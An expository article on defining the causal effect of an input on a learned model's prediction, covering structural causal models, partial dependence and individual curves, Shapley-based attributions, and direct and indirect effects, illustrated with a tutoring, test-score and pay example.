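# What counts as a causal effect of an input on a learned model's prediction

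## Structural equations, interventions and prediction functions

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that uses recorded facts about a case to predict something not yet known. For example, a hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of death from age and blood pressure. Software chooses the function by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes. Some people ask what effect a particular input has because they want to check the model for mistakes. Others, especially in the sciences, want to learn what causes the outcome itself, and they can need a quite different answer.

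Whether one thing has an effect on another is a causal question, and a table of past cases cannot answer it without outside knowledge. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), the joint distribution of diseases and symptoms (how often each combination occurs) does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Doctors know that it would not, but they did not learn this from the frequencies. The structural causal model, which Pearl did the most to develop, is a way of writing such knowledge down so that one can calculate with it.

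### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero if it is not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks to the level of the flame if it is on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 (high), someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, then the flame burns at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

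Real systems also contain influences that nobody has measured, so the general definition adds chance. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the model as four things together:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model explains;
- a function for each variable in V, written vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background factors that bear on it;
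- a probability distribution over U.

Drawing one value for each background factor and running the functions in causal order produces one complete case. Repeating this many times gives the distribution that a statistician would see in data.

The model's graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its parents, and most work assumes that the arrows never form a loop. The graph contains less information than the equations because an arrow marks only a possible direct influence, without specifying its form or size. Pearl stresses that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another.

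Much causal reasoning depends on how a third variable is related to the two of interest. A confounder is a common cause of both, X ← Z → Y, and it makes X and Y correlate even if neither influences the other. A mediator lies on the causal path, X → M → Y, and carries part or all of X's influence on Y. A collider is a common effect, X → C ← Y. It doesn't make X and Y correlate by itself, but holding it fixed can. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Once someone reports that at least one coin landed tails, the tosses become dependent, because if the first is heads, the second must be tails.

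The equations are causal because they come with a rule for changing them. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns at 1 whatever the knob setting. Solving the altered equations gives rare meat and a gas level still at 3. The intervention can change the effects of the flame but not its causes. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into the flame.

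### Why a regression equation is not a structural one

A fitted equation can look exactly like a structural equation. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show the difference with students' grades. Suppose that

Grade = α + β · (hours studied) + ε,

where the noise ε is independent of hours studied, and suppose that this equation is structural, so that a student who puts in one more hour gains β points on average. A teacher who has only the grades, and wants to estimate how long each student worked, can run a regression in the other direction:

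Hours studied = α′ + β′ · Grade + ε′.

The regression works well for the teacher's purpose. It predicts hours from grades that arose in the usual way, but it fails when someone sets a grade by hand. If the teacher gives a student a few extra points, the hours the student has already put in don't change.

Suppose β = 2, hours have variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. Grades then have variance 2² × 1 + 4 = 8 and covariance 2 with hours, so the teacher's best line for predicting hours from grades has slope 2/8 = 0.25. Across students, each extra point goes with a quarter of an hour more study, even though raising a grade has no effect on study.

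Part of the confusion comes from the equals sign, which allows terms to be moved from one side to the other. In *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, Bollen and Pearl (2012) suggest using the programmer's assignment symbol instead, as in Grade := α + β · (hours studied) + ε, where the variable on the left gets its value from the right and not the reverse. They also distinguish two meanings of "error". In a regression, the error is the difference between the outcome and the fitted line, and the fitting procedure makes it uncorrelated with the predictors. In a structural equation, the error stands for real influences outside the model, such as a student's motivation, which may well correlate with hours studied. Whether they do is a causal assumption that the modeller has to defend on grounds other than the fit.

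### Observing a value and setting it

In the standard notation for this distinction, E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if someone set X to x in every case.

Bareinboim and colleagues start with an example in which two dice are thrown, where X is the sum of the throws and Y is the first minus the second. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If an observer instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as without any report, because the report doesn't affect the dice.

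In a medical model from the same work, observed survival is higher among patients who take a certain drug, even though setting everyone to take it would lower survival. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs only in resistant people, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. A patient who takes the drug survives if resistant and dies otherwise. Among those who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would, so on average the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. Resistance is a confounder because it leads both to the prescription, through hypertension, and to survival. Resistant people make up 74% of those who take the drug, compared with 25% of the population.

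The two averages agree when the background factors behind Y have nothing to do with X. If Y := f_Y(X, U_Y), then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[f_Y(x, U_Y)]

E[Y | X = x] = E[f_Y(x, U_Y) | X = x]

and the condition in the lower line makes no difference if U_Y is independent of X. A randomised trial secures that independence by letting a coin or a lottery choose X. Without one, an analyst has to make assumptions about the graph, and can then use a graphical test, the back-door criterion, to check whether adjusting for other variables would remove the confounding.

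Many statisticians use the potential-outcome framework, in which Y_x is the value Y would take if someone set X to x. Bollen and Pearl cite proofs from 1998 that this framework and structural equations are logically equivalent, so a result in one carries over to the other.

Pearl sorts questions about X and Y into three levels, and a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, illustrates them with everyday examples. Association questions concern what seeing one thing implies about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions concern what would happen if someone took an action, such as doubling a price. Past sales alone cannot answer that question because customers may react to the new price. Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a headache that went away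 after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. A machine learning predictor that minimises squared error on past cases approximates the associational average, E[Y | X = x]. More data and a bigger network bring it closer to that average, which may be far from E[Y | do(X = x)], as it is for the drug.

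### Tutoring, test score and pay

A small invented model is enough to keep the various quantities apart. A lottery gives each student some number of tutoring hours, T. Students also differ in ability, A, which nobody observes. Because the hours come from a lottery, T and A are independent. Both are on a standardised scale with mean 0 and variance 1, so T = 1 means one standard deviation more tutoring than average. The other two equations are

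S := T + A (test score)

Y := S + A (later pay).

Ability affects pay both directly and through the test score. The graph has arrows T → S, A → S, S → Y and A → Y, and no arrow from T to Y. Test score is therefore a mediator between tutoring and pay. It is also a collider, since tutoring and ability both affect it. Ability is a confounder of score and pay.

Someone now trains a model to predict pay from tutoring hours and test score. Ability is missing from the data, but the two inputs together reveal it, because S = T + A rearranges to A = S − T. Putting this into the equation for pay gives

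Y = S + A = S + (S − T) = 2S − T.

The best predictor is f = 2S − T, and its error is zero for every student. Least squares finds the same weights without using ability. The variances are Var(T) = 1 and Var(S) = 2, and the covariances are Cov(T, S) = 1, Cov(T, Y) = 1 and Cov(S, Y) = 3. The weights w_T and w_S must satisfy w_T + w_S = 1 and w_T + 2w_S = 3, so w_T = −1 and w_S = 2.

The minus sign looks odd until one compares two students. One has T = 1 and A = 0, the other T = 0 and A = 1. Both score 1, but the first goes on to earn 1 and the second 2. At a given score, more tutoring means that less of the score came from ability, and the weight of −1 corrects for this. (Prediction without error is unrealistic, but it has a use: where two definitions of an effect give different numbers for this model, a poor fit cannot be the reason.)

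Written out in full, pay is Y = T + 2A. The slope of pay on tutoring alone is Cov(T, Y)/Var(T) = 1/1 = 1, and the slope of pay on test score alone is Cov(S, Y)/Var(S) = 3/2 = 1.5. Both slopes belong to the level of association. They describe best-fitting lines through students who happen to differ in tutoring or in score, and an analyst could compute them without knowing what causes what.

### Three questions about one input

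The predictor matches pay exactly for every student in the data, but it is not the structural equation for pay. Pay is S + A, while the prediction, written Ŷ to distinguish it from the outcome Y, is 2S − T. The direct causes of pay are therefore S and ability, while those of the prediction are S and tutoring.

However, f is a structural equation for its own output, Ŷ. The computer calculates Ŷ from the inputs using f, and anyone can check this by entering other values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by distinguishing the true features of an object from the inputs to the algorithm. Each input normally copies its true feature, but someone can change the input without changing the feature. The inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations among the true features. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in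 *Causal Dependence Plots*, add Ŷ to a causal model of the real attributes, with f as its equation, to trace how a change in those attributes affects the prediction.

Once the real attribute, the recorded input, the prediction and the outcome are separate variables, "What effect does tutoring have?" splits into three questions.

- What happens to the prediction if someone changes the recorded tutoring hours and leaves the recorded score alone? Nothing in the student's life changes, and the answer depends on f only.
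- What happens to the prediction if a student really gets more tutoring? The real score may move as well, and the model then receives both new values. The answer needs f together with the causal relations among the attributes, but no knowledge of what causes pay.
- What happens to pay if a student really gets more tutoring? This is a question about the world, and it had an answer before anyone trained a model.

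Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”*, distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". The effect of real tutoring on the prediction belongs partly to each, and a small example from Zhao shows why it should be treated separately. A model has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns the second, so Ŷ = X₂. Changing the recorded X₁ does nothing. But if X₂ in the world is the product of X₁ and some other random sign, flipping the real X₁ flips X₂ and therefore the prediction.

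The prediction and the outcome can also respond differently to the same attribute. Loftus and colleagues simulated parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary, with salary equal to F − P² plus noise. With funding held fixed, higher parental income therefore lowers salary. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict salary from P and F. Its predictions rose with parental income when funding was held fixed.

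Treating an input's importance score as its effect on the outcome can overstate or understate that effect. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) compared effects in small simulated models with scores from SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. In one simulation, the outcome causes the input, which gets a high score even though setting it by hand would not change the outcome. In another, an input affects the outcome only through a mediator that the model also receives. That input gets a low score, even though changing it in the world would have a large effect on the outcome. Tutoring has the same relation to the test score, though unobserved ability further complicates that case.

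## Changing the value fed to the model

The simplest way to find out what an input does is to change the value fed to the model, hold the other inputs fixed and measure how much the prediction changes. That change is the input effect. For the pay predictor, f = 2S − T, an extra unit of recorded tutoring lowers the prediction by 1 for every student, and an extra unit of recorded test score raises it by 2.

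### Recorded inputs and real attributes

The distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between a real attribute, X̃ⱼ, and its recorded input, Xⱼ, gives two kinds of structural equation, one that copies and one that predicts:

Xⱼ := X̃ⱼ

Ŷ := f(X₁, …, Xₙ)

The causal graph has no arrows between recorded inputs. If a clerk edits the tutoring entry in a student's file, the score entry does not change, even though tutoring affects students' actual scores.

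Now suppose that someone sets a group of inputs, X_G, to chosen values x_G. The intervention replaces the copying equation of each input in the group with a constant. The other inputs, X_rest, go on copying their attributes, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The prediction for a case becomes f(x_G, X_rest), and averaging over cases gives

E[Ŷ | do(X_G = x_G)] = E[f(x_G, X_rest)].

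An analyst who can run the model and has a sample of cases can compute the right-hand side. The only causal fact in the derivation is that the inputs cause the output.

The average prediction among cases that happen to have X_G = x_G is a different quantity, because those cases may also differ in their other inputs. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half, and the model returns the first, f = x₁. The average prediction is therefore 1 among cases where the second input is 1 and 0 among cases where it is 0. But setting the second input to either value in every case changes no predictions, so the average over all cases stays at 1/2.

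The tutoring example shows the same gap. Setting recorded tutoring to t for every student gives an average prediction of −t, because scores average 0 across all students. But students who actually had t units of tutoring have an average score of t, so their average prediction is 2t − t = t. Raising the recorded value by one unit therefore lowers the average prediction by 1, even though students who had one more unit of tutoring have predictions that are 1 higher on average.

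### Why confounding cannot arise

Ability confounds test score and pay, but it can affect the prediction Ŷ only through the recorded inputs, because the model never receives a student's ability. An analyst who holds the other recorded inputs fixed therefore blocks every path except the one under study.

Zhao puts this in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose there are two inputs, and an analyst wants to estimate the effect of X₁ on a real outcome by adjusting for X₂. The analyst must assume that the potential outcome Y(x₁) is independent of X₁ given X₂, which for most outcomes is a serious assumption about the world. The assumption holds automatically when the outcome is the model's prediction, because Ŷ(x₁) = f(x₁, X₂) is a fixed number once X₂ is given and is therefore independent of X₁.

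Nobody can observe one patient both with and without a drug, so a trial can only compare averages between groups. But anyone with access to f can run it on the same file with both values of an input and subtract one prediction from the other to get the individual effect. The −1 for tutoring is therefore the causal effect of an entry in a file on the model's prediction.

Causal estimates usually also require what statisticians call overlap, which means that there are real cases at the combinations of values the analyst compares. Software returns a prediction for any combination, so the calculation runs even without overlap. Zhao links a lack of overlap to extrapolation, or predicting for cases unlike those in the training data.

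### Curves for one case and for the average

Analysts usually plot input effects over a range of values. For case i and input j, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is

ICEᵢⱼ(v) = f(xᵢ with its j-th entry replaced by v).

The name is unfortunate, since nothing in the formula conditions on anything. The partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of the individual curves over N cases:

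PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ ICEᵢⱼ(v).

The partial dependence curve at v is the sample version of E[f(v, X_rest)], so it estimates the average prediction under do(Xⱼ = v). The curve therefore shows cause and effect for the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the curve shows association and not cause and effect, which is sound advice only about the patient's real outcome.

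For the pay predictor, the tutoring curve of a student with score s is 2s − v. These curves are parallel lines with slope −1, so their average also has slope −1. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for any linear model fitted by least squares, the individual curves and their average all have the input's coefficient as their slope, however strongly the inputs correlate.

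Partial dependence also works well for some nonlinear models. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) explain in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that if f is a function of one input plus a function of the rest, the curve recovers the first function up to an additive constant. If f is a product of two such functions, the curve recovers the first up to a constant factor.

That factor can be zero, as when f = x₁·x₂ and the two inputs are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 2 if x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 if x₂ is −1. The partial dependence of x₁ is x₁·E[X₂] = 0 at both values, so the plot is flat, as it would be for an input that f does not use, even though the change moves every prediction by 2. The effect is visible in the individual curves, half of which rise and half of which fall. The healthcare guide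 recommends plotting these curves alongside the average, or drawing separate averages for different values of a second input.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model such curves capture by adding up the curves for all the inputs and checking how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on new cases. They proved that if the inputs are independent, no other sum of one-input curves has a lower squared error. For the random signs, that best sum is the constant 0, which captures none of the variation.

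The guarantee fails when inputs depend on each other. Suppose two inputs are always equal and average 0, and again f = x₁·x₂. The prediction on every real case is then x₁², which a single curve could describe perfectly. But both partial dependence curves are flat at 0, because the averaging pairs each value of x₁ with values of x₂ that never occur with it. Selbæk and Hammer found that this matters in practice. When they scored curves from other explanation methods on 13 real datasets, 48% of the scores were above what would be the maximum if the inputs were independent.

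### A neural network as a structural model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, arrived at much the same quantity by treating a neural network as a structural causal model. Each unit in a layer calculates a number from the numbers in the previous layer, and each calculation can serve as a structural equation. Arrows run from one layer to the next, and background factors produce the inputs. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden layers, leaving only the inputs, the outputs and the function that connects them. For example, h := g(x) and ŷ := k(h) combine into ŷ := k(g(x)).

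They define the average causal effect of setting input i to α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ.

The baseline is the average of E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = v)] with v drawn uniformly between the input's lowest and highest values. If the average prediction is the same whatever value the input is set to, the effect is 0 everywhere, as it is for both random signs.

The effect of a single setting depends on the range chosen for the input. If recorded tutoring runs from −2 to 2, the baseline is 0 and the effect of setting tutoring to 1 is −1. If it runs from −2 to 4, the baseline is −1 and the same setting has an effect of 0. The difference between the effects of any two settings is the same for both ranges, so differences are safer to report.

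Many methods for explaining networks rely on the gradient, which gives the individual effect of a tiny change in an input, per unit of change. For one case u, the individual effect of changing input i is the new prediction minus the old one. If the input changes by a small amount ε, dividing the effect by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. The gradient can miss the effects of larger changes. If a loan model approves everyone with an income above 30,000, the gradient is zero for an applicant earning 20,000, even though another 15,000 would change the decision.

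Averaging f over the whole dataset for every setting of every input is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it. Let μ be the list of average input values, with α in place of the average of input i. A second-order Taylor expansion around μ gives

E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ (∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)(μ) · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

The first-order terms are zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. Input i is now a constant, so covariances involving it are also zero, and the rest come from the training data. The formula is exact for linear and quadratic functions. For the pay predictor, the second derivatives are zero, which leaves f(μ) = 2·0 − α = −α, as before. With another shortcut for the second derivatives, a calculation on a digit-recognition network with four hidden layers took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04.

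The method assumes that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images by pointing out that someone can paint over one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels. The assumption is easier to defend when recorded inputs are separated from the real attributes they describe, because entries in an ordinary input file never cause one another. The exception is a recurrent network that feeds each prediction back in as its next input, so that earlier inputs affect later ones. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the chosen input by hand and rerun the network on every training sequence, so that the change affects the later inputs too.

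Their most convincing experiment used simulated sequences in which only the first three values determined the correct label. A trained recurrent network labelled 98.94% of sequences correctly. The causal method gave positive effects to the first two values and zero to the third, while integrated gradients, a rival method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the case, gave the third value some credit. To test which method was right, the researchers replaced each value with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first value changed 1,956 predictions, in the second 9, and in the third none. The network therefore did not use the third value, even though that value helped determine the correct label.

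The other three experiments gave plausible results but are less decisive, because none includes a direct check as good as the noise test. For a network that classified iris flowers, the effects matched the known pattern that small petals indicate one species and large petals another. For a network trained on flight data, one test case was a landing on a slippery runway where the pilot could not brake in time. Sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown depended strongly on acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which agrees with the flight recorder report. A normal landing showed no clear pattern. In a network that draws digits, switching on the variable for a given digit brightened the pixels where that digit appears.

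### Inputs tied by definition

Some inputs cannot vary separately even in principle. Loftus and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a country's population, GDP and GDP per person. A country with 10 million people and a GDP of $200 billion has a GDP per person of $20,000. If the population is changed to 20 million and the other two inputs stay the same, the inputs describe a country that cannot exist. The model still returns a prediction, but Loftus and colleagues doubt that such a change has any interpretation.

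The tutoring example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the school finds a way to measure ability and adds it as a third input. Since S = T + A for every student, these three rules give identical predictions:

f₁ = 2S − T

f₂ = S + A

f₃ = T + 2A

All three rules predict pay without error, but the input effect of tutoring is −1 in the first, 0 in the second and +1 in the third. The rules differ only where S is not equal to T + A, which is never true of any student, so no amount of training data can distinguish between them. Which rule a learning program settles on depends on technical details such as its starting weights or a penalty on large weights. Each effect is correct for its own model, but the analyst can't treat any of them as something the model learned from the data.

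An analyst could change the population and recompute GDP per person to match. But the analyst has to decide whether total GDP stays fixed, and the result is the effect of changing both inputs together.

### Combinations that never occur

Correlated inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, a method that varies pregnancy status independently of sex will query the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Training doesn't constrain what the model predicts in such cases, so its predictions may be wrong.

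Hooker and Mentch simulated how much this matters. Their outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and they measured each input's importance by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled its values. When the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly, but the test somewhat favored them because the true relationship was linear, so they could extrapolate accurately.

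A smaller simulation shows where the errors come from. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was an irrelevant input with a correlation of 0.9 to it. Almost all the data therefore lay near the diagonal, with nothing in the corners where one input is high and the other low. The forest's predictions depended on x₁ alone near the diagonal, but also on x₂ in the empty corners. A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. A box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some data, which may be cases where both inputs are high or cases where both are low. The neural networks failed differently. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data agreed well near the diagonal but less and less away from it.

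The individual curves had the same fault. They followed the true relationship where there was data but could stray far from it elsewhere. The healthcare guide therefore advises against partial dependence when inputs are highly correlated, and adds that clinical data often violate the method's assumption that inputs are independent.

### Flat plots for models that discriminate

If training does not constrain f at unrealistic combinations of inputs, someone can also choose its values there on purpose. Xin and colleagues altered models to produce misleading partial dependence plots while keeping nearly all their original predictions on realistic cases. Using about 100,000 records from a French car insurance dataset, they nearly flattened the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicts reoffending from COMPAS data, a set of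 records on criminal defendants in Florida.

The plots can mislead even without strong correlations between inputs. In a simulation with six inputs and a correlation of just 0.3 between each pair, which is hard to see in a scatter plot, the altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions. Its plots showed little effect for an input that mattered and a clear upward trend for one that did not.

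Plotting every individual curve can expose the trick, because some of the curves have odd shapes. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves reveals far less. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence to show that a model is fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, particularly when the company supplying the plot has a stake in the result.

### Keeping to realistic cases

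One remedy is to use only realistic combinations of inputs. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each individual curve that lies within the range of the data, given that case's other inputs. But they warn against averaging only the marked parts, because the average can include the effects of other inputs.

The pay predictor shows how large this error can be. Suppose tutoring and ability both follow normal distributions, and call a combination of tutoring and score realistic if it implies an ability within two standard deviations of the mean, as is true of about 95% of students. Every individual tutoring curve still has slope −1. At T = 0 the realistic scores run from −2 to 2, and the average prediction is 0. At T = 1 they run from −1 to 3, so the average loses some low scorers and gains some high scorers. The average prediction is then about 0.02, which suggests almost no effect,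 whereas without the restriction it would be −1. Narrowing the band reverses the sign of the effect and moves it toward +1, the slope an analyst gets by comparing real students.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept some of this error in return for protection against manipulation. Their method, ManifoldShap, is a version of Shapley values, which divide one prediction among its inputs. It replaces the average E[f(x_G, X_rest)] with

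E[f(X) | do(X_G = x_G), X ∈ Z],

where Z is a region of realistic cases. In effect, it sets the chosen inputs by hand, throws out any combination that falls outside Z and averages the rest. Z can be the region where the density of the data exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that contains a given share of the data. A larger Z brings the result closer to the unrestricted effect, and a smaller one makes it harder to manipulate.

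One experiment tested ManifoldShap on a function equal to its first input, with a second, irrelevant input correlated with the first at 0.85. Shapley values based on the unrestricted average were larger for the first input in all 500 cases, while ManifoldShap wrongly gave the second input the larger value in 4% of them. A modified version of the function depended heavily on the second input outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data, and its error on test data was still zero. For this version, the unrestricted method gave the irrelevant input the larger value in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

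Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers for the COMPAS data and for crime data on US communities. On realistic cases, these used only race (COMPAS) or the percentage of white residents (crime data). Elsewhere, they used only two invented columns. The unrestricted values ranked an invented column first more often than the sensitive attribute. ManifoldShap ranked the sensitive attribute first for most cases and never ranked an invented column first. However, the classifiers switched to the invented columns at the edge of the same region Z that defined realistic cases, and a real attacker might put the switch elsewhere.

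Borgonovo and colleagues prefer to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs do not predict. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the correlations, this produces new cases with the same distribution as the originals. They note that the method measures the information unique to that input. That information differs from the effect of setting the input to a given value.

The two sides seem to disagree about what f is. Janzing and colleagues treat it as a program, so its output for an unusual input is as much a fact about it as any other output. Averages that preserve the dependence between inputs in the data can credit an input that the program never uses, which is also why Taufiq and colleagues reject conditional Shapley values. Xin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Grömping that defends partial dependence on similar grounds, as conceptually sounder than its main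 rivals. Hooker and Mentch treat f as an estimate of a relationship in the data, so they don't regard its outputs as estimates of anything where there is no data.

Which view fits depends on the inputs the model will receive. If applicants can misstate one field on a loan form, the model will receive impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired, and the bank should know what the model predicts for them. An auditor who wants to know how the model treated last year's applicants doesn't need those predictions.

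## Changing the real attribute and letting other inputs follow

If a clerk adds one unit to the tutoring entry in a student's file, predicted pay falls by 1. If the student actually gets one more unit of tutoring, the test score rises too, the model receives both new values, and predicted pay rises by 1. To calculate the second effect, an analyst needs to know how the attributes affect one another and how f turns them into a prediction.

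### Adding the prediction to a causal model

When Loftus and colleagues add the prediction to a causal model of the attributes, its equation is f, with no noise of its own. For the pay predictor, with T set by the lottery, this gives

S := T + A

Ŷ := 2S − T.

Real pay is not in the equations because the prediction no longer depends on it once training is over. The equations also assume that the file records tutoring and scores correctly.

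Setting T to t changes the prediction along two paths, T → Ŷ and T → S → Ŷ. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ŷ = 2(t + A) − t = t + 2A, so each unit of tutoring adds 1 to the prediction. Ability has an effect of 2, entirely through the test score, even though it is not an input to the model. Loftus and colleagues suggest using such calculations to check whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute that is not among its inputs.

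### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that an attribute X changes from x* to x. Let M stand for the other inputs that X affects, and M(x) for the values they would take if someone set X to x. Any remaining inputs keep their values, so the prediction can be written f(x, m). Applied to a prediction, the definitions that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives for outcomes become:

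- total effect: E[f(x, M(x))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]
- controlled direct effect at m: E[f(x, m)] − E[f(x*, m)]
- natural direct effect: E[f(x, M(x*))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]
- natural indirect effect: E[f(x*, M(x))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]

The controlled direct effect holds M at one chosen value in every case. The natural direct effect holds M at the value it would have had in each case under x*. The natural indirect effect keeps X at x* and changes M to the value it would have had if X had changed. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct arrow from X to Ŷ.

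For one more unit of tutoring, from T = 0 to T = 1, the score goes from A to 1 + A:

| Effect on predicted pay | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | (2(1 + A) − 1) − 2A | +1 |
| Controlled direct, at any score s | (2s − 1) − 2s | −1 |
| Natural direct | (2A − 1) − 2A | −1 |
| Natural indirect | 2(1 + A) − 2A | +2 |

A matrix makes it easier to add up paths when there are many attributes. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which deals with how people can change a model's decision about them, uses a matrix A (not ability) for a linear model. The entry in row i and column j is the direct influence of attribute i on attribute j. The entries of A² then add up the effects along all two-arrow paths, those of A³ along all three-arrow paths, and so on. If there are d attributes and no loops, no path has more than d − 1 arrows, so the sum I + A + A² + … has no nonzero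 terms after Aᵈ⁻¹. Multiplying this sum by the weights of a linear predictor gives every attribute's total effect on the prediction. In the tutoring example, the only nonzero entry of A is the 1 from tutoring to score, and the weights are −1 for tutoring and 2 for the score. The total effect of tutoring is −1 + 1 · 2 = 1. The total effect of the score is 2, the same as its direct effect, because the score affects no other input.

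For a smooth nonlinear predictor, the chain rule does the same job for small changes:

dŶ/dT = ∂f/∂T + (∂f/∂S) · (dS/dT).

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) builds this rule into the integrated gradients method. Its main formula counts only indirect effects that pass through one other input, and an extension handles longer chains.

### Effects that do not add up

In the tutoring example, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total, −1 + 2 = 1. This holds for linear models but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose a model correctly predicts this patient's recovery with f(x, m) = x · m, where x is 1 for treatment and m is 1 for aspirin. Treatment then raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1.

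But the natural direct effect is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The natural indirect effect is f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0, because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The controlled direct effect is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it.

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. For the patient, the direct effect is 0 and the reverse indirect effect is f(1, 0) − f(1, 1) = −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. An analyst who reports the share of the total effect that runs through a mediator is therefore assuming something close to linearity.

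### Parental income, school funding and salary

The salary simulation by Loftus and colleagues has curved relationships, so the effects depend on where one starts. In full, the model is

P drawn evenly from 0 to 1.5 (parental income)

F := 2P³ + noise (school funding)

Salary := F − P² + noise,

where both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2. With funding fixed, going from the lowest income to the highest lowers salary by 1.5² = 2.25. If funding follows income, the same change adds 2 · 1.5³ = 6.75 through funding, for a total of +4.5.

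The researchers draw causal dependence plots to see how a trained model uses these attributes. For each case and each value of P on a grid, they calculate what the other attributes would have been, keeping that case's noise terms fixed, and feed the result to f. The predictions for each case form a curve, and the main line is the average of these curves. In a total dependence plot, funding changes with income, while in a natural direct dependence plot it stays at its observed value.

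The first predictor they tried was linear, so its direct plot is a straight line. Its total plot is curved because funding rises with the cube of income. The equations imply that, with plenty of data, least squares gives income a weight of about −0.68 and funding a weight of about 0.80. Over the full range of income, the direct effect on the prediction is then about −1.0 and the total effect about +4.4. The linear model comes close to the true total effect but gives less than half of the true direct effect.

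The random forest got the sign of the direct effect wrong, probably because funding tracks income so closely that its training data had almost no cases where one was high and the other low. Its direct plot was fairly flat, especially for incomes below 1, and someone looking only at that plot might conclude that income hardly matters to the predictions. The total plot rose much more steeply and was closer to the true total effect.

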